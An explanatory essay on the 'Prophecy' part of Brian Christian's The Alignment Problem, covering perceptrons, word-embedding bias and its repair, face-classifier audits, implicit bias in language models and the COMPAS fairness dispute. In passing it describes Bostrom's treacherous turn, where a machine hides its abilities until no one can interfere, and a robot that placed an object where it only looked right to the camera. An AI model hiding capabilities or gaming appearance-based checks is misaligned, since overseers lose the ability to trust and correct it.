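# Bias, fairness and transparency in prediction: the "Prophecy" section of Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem"

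## What "Prophecy" argues, and how a machine learns to predict

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* is a 2020 book by the American writer Brian Christian about computer systems that learn from data and the ways they fail to do what their makers wanted. Christian interviewed about a hundred researchers for it, beginning in 2016. The book won a science communication award from the US National Academies, and the *New York Times* listed it among the five best books on artificial intelligence. Rohin Shah, who reviewed it in 2020 for AI safety researchers, praised it mainly as a history of ideas whose outcomes those readers mostly knew already.

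Christian defines the alignment problem as the task of making sure that models "capture our norms and values" and that they "understand what we mean or intend, and, above all, do what we want" (p. 12, quoted in Grabb, 2024). The difficulty is getting an AI system to do what people want and mean, and not only what its data and objective literally specify. The book approaches this in three parts. "Prophecy" covers systems that predict, "Agency" systems that learn to act by trial and reward, and "Normativity" attempts to have machines learn what people value by watching or asking them.

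"Prophecy" has three chapters. "Representation" deals with image recognition that works badly for dark-skinned people and with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use in place of words. "Fairness" covers a disputed score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. "Transparency" is about a pneumonia model in which asthma counted as a good sign. Christian put these cases first because they had already happened when he wrote. He called this part of the book an "on-ramp" in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). It was meant for readers who had never thought about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of artificial general intelligence (a system with the full range of human mental abilities). He thought the field could now retire some of its thought experiments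 because it had real cases to point to.

An argument about prediction also runs through the chapters. A model may describe the world as it is, but once a court or an employer acts on that description, Christian writes on page 49, the model is "changing the world, in ways large and small". He admits that he persuaded by telling stories, "by osmosis", and avoided point and counterpoint, which makes the section pleasant to read but slightly hard to argue with. The thesis that connects its cases is clearer in the interviews.

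### A machine with four light cells

Christian begins his explanation of systems that only predict with the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated for the US Office of Naval Research in 1958. It learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

The idea behind it was about fifteen years old. Warren McCulloch, a neurologist, and Walter Pitts, a homeless teenage logician whom McCulloch had more or less taken in, had described the nerve cell as a simple calculating device that adds up its inputs and sends out a pulse only if the total passes a threshold. Rosenblatt added a way for the device to find its own settings.

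A perceptron takes in some numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the results. If the sum is greater than a threshold θ, the output is 1, and if not, the output is 0:

output 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > θ, otherwise 0.

Training consists of showing it examples for which somebody knows the correct output. When the output is right, nothing changes. When the output is 0 and should have been 1, the procedure adds each input to its own weight, so that the sum will come out higher next time. When the output is 1 and should have been 0, it subtracts each input from its weight. An input of zero leaves its weight alone, which means that a correction only touches the inputs that took part in the mistake. (In the full version the threshold moves as well, in the opposite direction. Here it can stay at zero.)

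Suppose a machine has four light cells in a row. Each cell gives 1 if it detects the mark and 0 if it does not, so 0 0 1 1 is a card with a mark covering the two right-hand cells. An output of 1 means "right", an output of 0 means "left", and all four weights start at zero.

| Card | Correct answer | Weighted sum | Output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | right | 0 | left (wrong) | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
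| 1 1 1 0 | left | 1 | right (wrong) | −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 | right | 0 | left (wrong) | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 1 0 0 | left | −1 | left (correct) | −1, 0, 1, 2 |

After three mistakes, the machine correctly sorts all four cards, as well as cards it was not trained on. A mark on a single cell gives a sum of −1, 0, 1 or 2 depending on the cell, so the output is "left" for the two cells on the left and "right" for the two on the right. The weights came from the corrections, without anyone writing a rule for left and right.

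In standard terms, the *model* in this toy example is the formula with its four adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. The *training data* are the four cards with their correct answers. The *objective* is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, which here is the number of wrong outputs on those cards.

Suppose the trainer had happened to pick a different set of four cards: 0 0 1 1 and 0 1 1 1 for "right", 1 0 0 0 and 0 1 0 0 for "left". Shown these in order, the machine makes one mistake, on the first card. Its weights then settle at 0, 0, 1, 1, and it makes no more errors on the four. But if it is shown 1 1 1 0, a wide mark lying mostly on the left, the sum is 1 and the output is "right". No left-hand mark in the training data had extended past the middle, so no correction pushed the left-hand weights below zero. Training fully met its objective, but the machine still cannot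 reliably tell left from right.

The trainer cared about sides, but the procedure measured errors on four particular cards. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people care about, and real systems often contain another one in the labels themselves. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who the police arrested again. Rearrest then stands in for reoffending, and no amount of training on the records will reveal where the two differ.

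### Why one unit was not enough

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a book of proofs about what perceptrons cannot do. The simplest case concerns two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a unit that should give 1 when one or the other is on but not both. Call the weights *u* and *v*. The unit needs four things:

- With both inputs off it must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
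- With only *a* on it must give 1, so *u* > θ.
- With only *b* on it must give 1, so *v* > θ.
- With both on it must give 0, so *u* + *v* ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives *u* + *v* > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so *u* + *v* > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works, however long the training goes on.

Two layers of units are enough to overcome this limit. One unit computes "*a* or *b*", another computes "*a* and *b*", and a final unit fires when the first is on and the second is off. The difficulty was training such a network. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output for each unit, and no one knows what that is for units in the middle of a network. Funding for neural networks and interest in them dwindled in the 1970s.

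Backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change in any weight, in any layer, would change the final error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires units whose outputs vary smoothly over at least part of their range, because a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative. The units also cannot simply output their weighted sums because, as Christian explained to Wiblin and Harris, layers of purely linear units combine into a single linear response, so the extra layers add nothing.

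By 2012 researchers also had ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs assembled by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues. The training set for its annual contest contained about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. Researchers could also use graphics processors, chips built for video games that could carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two of these chips to train AlexNet, a network with eight layers of weights, about 650,000 units and 60 million connections. The contest allowed five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

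The gap was large enough to redirect the field. Yet the procedure is still recognisably the one used with the four light cells, with labelled examples, a measure of error and small corrections to the weights. GPT-3, the language model that was new when Christian gave the interview, had 175 billion connections and learned by predicting missing pieces of text. Nobody can look at 60 million weights and see what the machine is doing, as anybody can with the weights −1, 0, 1, 2.

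### One project or two

Two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, grew up around the failures of such systems. Both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI ethics focused on fairness, transparency and accountability, and on the people whom deployed systems affect. AI safety began with alignment and system safety in the engineering sense, and many of its members worry most about AI far more capable than today's.

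Christian's central claim is that their work belongs to one project. People want machine-learning systems to do what they want, whether the systems are "six-parameter linear classifiers that do parole recommendations" or language models with a hundred billion parameters. About half of his interviewees agreed when he suggested this to them. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of its rival Anthropic, agreed and told Christian that people underrated how closely the problems were related even at a technical level.

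Christian remembers the two sides becoming visible together in the summer of 2016. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had reported on racial disparities in COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed in the "Fairness" chapter. Amodei and five colleagues had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned abstract worries about future machines into five problems that researchers could study on existing ones. One of the five is distributional shift, in which a system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. This is why the four-cell machine failed on the wide left-hand mark, and why a face recogniser trained mostly on pale faces fails on dark ones. At this level, the claim seems hard to deny.

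What researchers do gives less support to the idea that AI safety and AI ethics are one project. Christian said in 2021 that his view had aged well, and pointed to papers with authors from both camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one community. They also report that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, only slightly more than the 52.9 per cent found when the labels are shuffled at random. They sorted papers by keywords, and by the same keywords, just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

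Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how papers in each field discuss the other. They had a language model grade 3,555 papers, checked a sample by hand, and classed 95.4 per cent as "disengagement". Only 59 papers combined the two fields' concerns and engaged seriously with both. The label is a little unkind, since a paper gets it simply by sticking to its own subject. More important for Christian's claim, the study also found that researchers in both fields work on many of the same problems, including opaque models, bad benchmarks, shifts in the data, and how to learn what people value. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) found similar evidence in an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. Of the 383 safety papers they read, most of them peer-reviewed, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are everyday problems in present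 systems. But their search ended in November 2023 and left out most of what safety researchers post online without peer review, where extreme risk is probably a more common topic.

The two fields share problems but few papers. Separate habits or a real difference in subject might explain this. A safety researcher could object that Christian stretches the word "alignment" too far. A parole formula with six weights has no plans and cannot notice that someone is about to correct it, and whoever dislikes its output can retrain it or throw it away. Alignment became a field because people feared systems for which this is no longer true. One such fear is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a machine hides its abilities until no one can interfere. If that is the hard part, success with parole scores is little evidence of progress on it, and using the same name for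 both may make it look closer to solved than it is. Shah does not go that far, but remarks that the book's last part goes "much more deeply into the alignment problem" than the parts before it.

In the 2021 interview, Christian answered that advanced AI would probably grow out of familiar machine learning and fail in familiar ways. His example was a robot at OpenAI that was supposed to move an object to a certain spot but moved it to a place that only looked correct from the camera's angle. Christian called this ordinary misalignment rather than deception, because the training examples had never separated being in the right place from appearing to be there. This is the same problem as the missing wide card, and Christian's answer works well for such cases. It works less well for a system that does model the people overseeing it, and Christian granted that the same line of development would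 eventually lead to deception.

Christian also stretched the word in the other direction, suggesting that climate change is an alignment problem. Societies maximised profit and output, he argued, and the variables they left out grew out of control. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that people have long known that profit and the common interest diverge, and that the problem persists because particular groups gain from it. Christian conceded the point. If some failures persist because somebody benefits, describing them as a gap between what "we" want and what the machine does leaves out the main reason they continue.

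The computer scientist Rediet Abebe and the economist Maximilian Kasy made roughly this complaint, from the other side, in "The Means of Prediction", an essay in Boston Review's 2021 collection *Redesigning AI*. Their slides of the same year, Abebe and Kasy (2021), *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, set out their objections to the standard definitions of fairness. Suppose a bank decides whom to lend to by how much each loan will earn. If fairness requires only equal treatment of equally profitable customers, the bank's decisions can count as fair whatever made some customers less profitable. This definition applies only to the decision itself, so inequality outside the algorithm does not count. It also compares only groups, so it permits any amount of inequality within a group. Abebe and Kasy would ask instead how introducing the algorithm affects inequality,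 and who has the power to pick its objective.

Kasy has since turned the argument into a book, whose main contention is that the basic conflicts over AI are between people with different interests, not between humans and machines. Autor (2026), also an economist, calls this almost self-evidently correct in his review. In another review, *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) objects that Kasy's framework still mostly addresses predictive AI. That hardly matters for "Prophecy", where every case involves prediction, though it may be a weakness in a book about AI in general.

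Wolfson, in the newsletter piece *New Event*, noticed that the book's conclusion admits that human values do not line up neatly, and wondered whether machines aligned with values might universalise some people's at the expense of others'. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on systems that must serve people who want different things, but dropped it when the book was already eighteen months late. By 2024 he was asking "Whose values are the ones being aligned to?" in an interview with the National Academies, which Hamilton (2024) published as *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*. He called this political side of AI inextricable, but treated it as one more thing to settle alongside the technical challenges. For Abebe and Kasy it comes first, because the choice of objective determines what counts as an error.

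The same disagreement appears in the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted. The two fields overlap most directly on values. Some of the bridging papers apply a method from safety research, such as training a model on people's judgements of its outputs, to the question of whose values a system should embody. The confrontational papers express doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target.

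## How bias enters through training data and word embeddings

People can recognise some failures without debating whose values should count. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who is also Black, as "gorillas". He posted the result on Twitter. Google apologised and soon removed the label, which was still missing when *Wired* magazine checked in 2018.

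The usual explanation is that the system had learned from too few photographs of Black people. Christian treats this as a constant risk, since there is "always proportionately less data available about minorities" (p. 29, quoted by Grabb). A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible can also do badly on a small group, because mistakes on that group barely affect the total. If the group supplies 4 per cent of the photographs, getting a third of them wrong adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the total error.

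Missing photographs were probably only part of the problem. Google's software had also confused white people with dogs and seals. Hardly anyone remembers those errors, whereas labeling Black people as gorillas repeated an old racist insult. More photographs would have made that mistake rarer, but standard training would still have treated it much like calling a seal a dog. In *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*, an interview with CITRIS, a University of California institute, Christian suggests using a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Such a model might have left the picture without a caption.

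Christian's historical parallel is the Shirley card, a reference photograph of a white woman that Kodak supplied to photo laboratories. Technicians adjusted their machines until Shirley's skin looked right, which made dark skin come out badly. Nobody had to intend this, and people who looked like Shirley could easily miss it. A model is similarly tuned to the people in its training data, and it can work badly for people unlike them.

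### Measuring the gap

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, ran into the problem when face-detection software failed to find her face. She and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research then measured a related problem in three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018, *Gender Shades*).

Existing test sets were poorly suited to this. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin. They built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin types, of which the first three counted as lighter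 and the last three as darker. The programs made these errors, in per cent:

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50 per cent. IBM's overall rate was 12.1 per cent, but its errors were unevenly distributed, which makes that rate less tolerable than it sounds.

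The portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so worse photographs might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members included both lighter and darker people, and the gap remained. This is strong evidence that the programs worked unequally, but weaker evidence of why. None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so the shortage of darker faces in it is an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin colour might be standing in for face shapes, or for ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that a later analysis by Muthukumar concluded that skin type itself has a minimal effect on the classification.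 If so, a company could balance its data by skin colour and still have too few faces with the features that cause the errors.

Buolamwini sent her results to the three companies. In Christian's account, only IBM answered constructively and promised to improve, but all three released better versions. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a repeat of the audit in 2019, the error rate for darker women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker women. The companies could evidently fix much of the problem once someone measured it and named them publicly.

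### How word2vec turns text into vectors

The difficulty with language was prejudice in the text rather than a lack of data. Newspapers and websites contain billions of sentences about women.

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, learns word embeddings from plain text that nobody has labelled. In one version, each word starts with two vectors of random numbers, *v* for its role as the current word and *u* for its role as a neighbour. The program moves through the text one word at a time. For each current word *w* and each word *c* that stands near it, it calculates the probability that the model gives to that neighbour:

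P(*c* | *w*) = exp(*u*ᶜ · *v*ʷ) / Σₖ exp(*u*ᵏ · *v*ʷ)

The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator sums over every word *k* in the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training then adjusts the vectors slightly to make the true neighbour more probable. Summing over millions of words takes too long, so practical versions compare the true neighbour with a few words drawn at random. Two words that tend to have the same neighbours receive similar corrections and end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear side by side.

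Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are:

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Differences between vectors also turned out to carry meaning. To complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to …", a program calculates *b* − *a* + *c* and finds the word whose vector is closest to the result. Given "man", "king" and "woman", it returns "queen".

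*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from another answer produced by the same method. The researchers used an embedding trained on Google News, which represents each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. They also had a program search for pairs of words that differ in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he". It returned "queen" and "king", but also "nurse" and "surgeon", and "sewing" and "carpentry". Ten US crowd-workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 29 pairs (19 per cent), at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype.

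Counting phrases would have missed some of this bias. "Male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual. But the vector for "nurse" is still closer to "woman" than to "man", because it depends on all the words that appear around "nurse".

The headline analogies are weaker evidence than they look. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the standard code prevents the program from returning any of the three words in the question. When they removed this restriction, "man is to doctor as woman is to …" gave "doctor", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" gave "computer programmer". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, so subtracting one and adding the other often gives a result closest to the starting word. Removing the restriction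 also affects the admired analogies. "Man is to king as woman is to …" gives "king", and accuracy on a standard set of analogies drops from 74 to 21 per cent.

Nissim and colleagues also found a paper whose researchers had accidentally reversed a query about race and still reported a racist analogy from the results. People can easily find what they expect in a list of ten candidates. This criticism weakens the 19 per cent figure less, because that figure came from a search for pairs of words rather than a question with one missing word. The search also cannot return "doctor" as both words in a pair, but it shows that many stereotyped contrasts are parallel to the one between "she" and "he". Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases.

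### Taking gender out

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the stereotypes and keep the rest. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and found the single direction that accounts for most of these differences. This *gender direction*, *g*, is a vector of length 1.

The repair has two steps. *Neutralising* removes from a word such as "nurse" whatever part of its vector lies along *g*:

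*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, *g* = (1, 0) pointed towards "he", and "nurse" was at (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so "nurse" leans towards "she". Subtracting −0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). The full procedure then rescales the vector to length 1, giving (0, 1).

Neutralising a word does not make it equally close to both members of a pair. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, "grandmother" is at (−0.6, 0.8), "grandfather" is at (0.8, 0.6), and "babysit" is at (0, 1) after neutralising. The cosine similarity of "babysit" is then 0.8 to "grandmother" but only 0.6 to "grandfather". *Equalising* gives the pair the same second coordinate, the average of 0.8 and 0.6, and first coordinates of equal size and opposite sign. The pair moves to about (−0.71, 0.7) and (0.71, 0.7), so "babysit" has a similarity of 0.7 to both.

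After the repair, the crowd-workers judged 6 per cent of the top 150 analogies stereotyped, down from 19 per cent, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning. To decide which words should keep their gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a dictionary to help choose 218 words that are gendered by definition, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They acknowledged that the choice is subjective and should depend on how the embedding will be used. Equalising can also remove useful differences between words, such as the legal sense of "grandfather", as in grandfathering a regulation, which "grandmother" lacks.

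Gonen and Goldberg raised a more serious objection three years later in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used a standard algorithm to sort the repaired vectors into two clusters without giving it gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the repair and about 50 per cent by chance.

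Bias remains because neutralising changes only one direction out of 300. "Nurse" no longer lies nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because these words all moved together. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words, and it correctly predicted the original gender leaning of 89 per cent of 4,000 others. A program that screens job applications could pick up the same pattern even if the applications contained no pronouns. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect bias and seen some improvement in it, but they relied mainly on the measure their repair was designed to reduce, and that measure improved even though bias remained.

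### Description and use

A better test than analogies was already available. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017, adapted the Implicit Association Test. In that psychological test, people sort words by pressing keys, and they respond faster when the words that share a key seem to them to belong together. Caliskan and her colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. For a word *w* and two sets of words, *A* and *B*, they calculated

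*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

Let *A* be career words such as "salary" and "office", and *B* family words such as "wedding" and "parents". A positive score means that *w* lies closer to career. The test compares the average score of one set of names, *X* (John, Paul, Mike), with that of another, *Y* (Amy, Joan, Lisa), and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores:

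*d* = [mean *s* over *X* − mean *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y*

Shuffling the names between the two sets many times shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In an embedding trained on web text, men's names were closer to career words and women's names were closer to family words. The same method found that flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were.

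Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors for fifty occupations with American employment statistics. The strength of each occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation, so to that extent the embedding accurately reflected the job market.

A hypothetical case from Bolukbasi and colleagues shows why Christian's distinction between describing the world and changing it is useful. In it, a search engine ranks the web pages of two computer science students, which are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the engine uses an embedding in which programming is closer to "John", it puts his page first, which makes Mary a little harder to find.

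Some associations that models learn from text reflect facts about the world. Most nurses are women, for example, and a model that ignores this is less accurate. Social scientists rely on such associations when they use old texts to trace how stereotypes and occupations changed. But no employment statistic supports an association between African American names and unpleasantness. Models can also amplify the bias in their training data. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work on image recognition in which the trained models showed more gender bias than the data they were trained on.

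Even a true average may be of little use for judging a particular person. Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and the chance that the woman is the doctor is *p*. Then it emerges that she recently performed surgery. If a share *D* of doctors and a share *N* of nurses perform surgery, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

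P(the woman is the doctor) = *pD* / [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*N*]

If nurses never operate, *N* is zero and the answer is 1, whatever the value of *p*. The average matters only to the extent that evidence about the person leaves doubt, and an employer reading an application usually has such evidence. John's and Mary's pages are equally good evidence, so someone searching for a programmer has no good reason to want them ranked by name.

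The two sides also differ over where to intervene. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred to err towards neutrality in the embedding itself. Arvind Narayanan, Caliskan's co-author, argued in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* against trying to sanitise the language, and for an explicit way of deciding what is acceptable. His position looks stronger after Gonen and Goldberg's result, though it requires someone to decide what is acceptable in each application.

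### Language models that pass the obvious tests

The chatbots of the 2020s still turn words into vectors, but companies also train them on human judgements of their answers, which makes open stereotyping rare. On a standard bias test, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, correctly answered 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions by saying there was not enough information. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested for bias less directly in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about home and work, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern home, plus the share of Ben's that concern work, minus 1. An even split gives 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one gives 1.

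Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias in 19 of the 21. Given the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 in one typical answer attached all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white". Some of this may come from the colours, since English has phrases like "dark mood" and "black day" that have nothing to do with race. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the test used African names. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then tended to recommend the white one for an executive post and the Black one for a secretarial post. The bias in such decisions was weaker than in the word lists, and the models refused about a fifth of the requests.

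Like repairing the embedding, training on human approval seems to have reduced the measured bias but left associations in place. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence that removing explicit bias may leave implicit bias untouched. Still, the training does some good. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without such training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of those with it did.

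The hospital puzzle comes from a recent experiment on the same tension. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 420 conversations each. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that the man or the woman had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule. In further experiments, the models read about a person who had reasoned in the same way and rated that person's competence and morality. They condemned the person more harshly than human participants had in an earlier study. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Training had given these two a fairly accurate estimate and a rule against voicing it, but no way to decide when each should apply.

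## The COMPAS dispute and why fairness criteria conflict

Courts and parole boards also have to decide how far an average should count against an individual. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of about 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 facts, such as age, offence and work record, and gave a man one point for each fact on which men like him had broken parole less often than average. Men with high totals had rarely broken parole, and Illinois soon adopted tables of this kind. Two officials with the same file would reach the same total, which was not guaranteed when officials relied on judgement.

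The case for COMPAS was much the same. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that began the dispute, reports that Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Its COMPAS scores draw on 137 questions, none of which is about race. Defendants answer them, or staff fill in the answers from criminal records. Some questions are about the defendant's past, such as whether a parent went to prison. Others are about whether the defendant agrees with statements like "A hungry person has a right to steal".

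Supporters hoped that accurate scores would let courts lock up fewer people. In 2014, Virginia judges using a tool other than COMPAS sent nearly half of nonviolent felony defendants to alternatives to prison. But a score can also lead to a longer sentence. In Wisconsin, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

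### Two readings of the same table

ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide who should wait for trial in jail. Its reporters matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated scores of 5 to 10, which Northpointe calls medium or high, as high risk. For the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in this part of the study, the results were:

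| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared their risk labels. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a high-risk label, a false positive rate of 44.9 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for white defendants. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.7 per cent compared with 28.0 per cent for Black defendants.

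Northpointe replied by comparing defendants who had received the same label. Among those labelled high risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could infer about the same risk from the label for either group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, which is correct as far as the arithmetic goes.

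The racial disparity grew when ProPublica's reporters raised their cutoff, which some critics thought was too low. When they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labeled high risk.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the competing standards exact definitions:

- **Calibration:** people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.
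- **Predictive parity:** people above the high-risk cutoff reoffend at the same rate in every group.
- **Error rate balance:** the false positive rate is the same in every group, and so is the false negative rate.

A score can be calibrated without having predictive parity, which requires high-risk people in each group to reoffend at the same rate. Suppose a score of 6 means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups, and a score of 9 means 90 per cent. If most high-risk people in one group score 6 and most in the other score 9, the high-risk people in the two groups will reoffend at different rates. COMPAS approximately met both standards at ProPublica's cutoff, but failed error rate balance at every cutoff Chouldechova examined.

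### Why the criteria conflict

Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and write FPR and FNR for the two error rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. It also wrongly labels (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR people high risk. Among everyone with the label, the ratio of wrong to right is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

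(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 0.51/0.49 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65, or about 45 per cent, for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65, or about 28 per cent, for white defendants. In a thousand people from each group, that is 221 false alarms among the 490 Black defendants who do not reoffend and 169 among the 610 white defendants who do not. The rate is higher in the group with the higher base rate because that group has more false alarms and fewer people who do not reoffend.

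The conflict also arises without a cutoff. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) treats scores as probabilities and sets three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. People who do not reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

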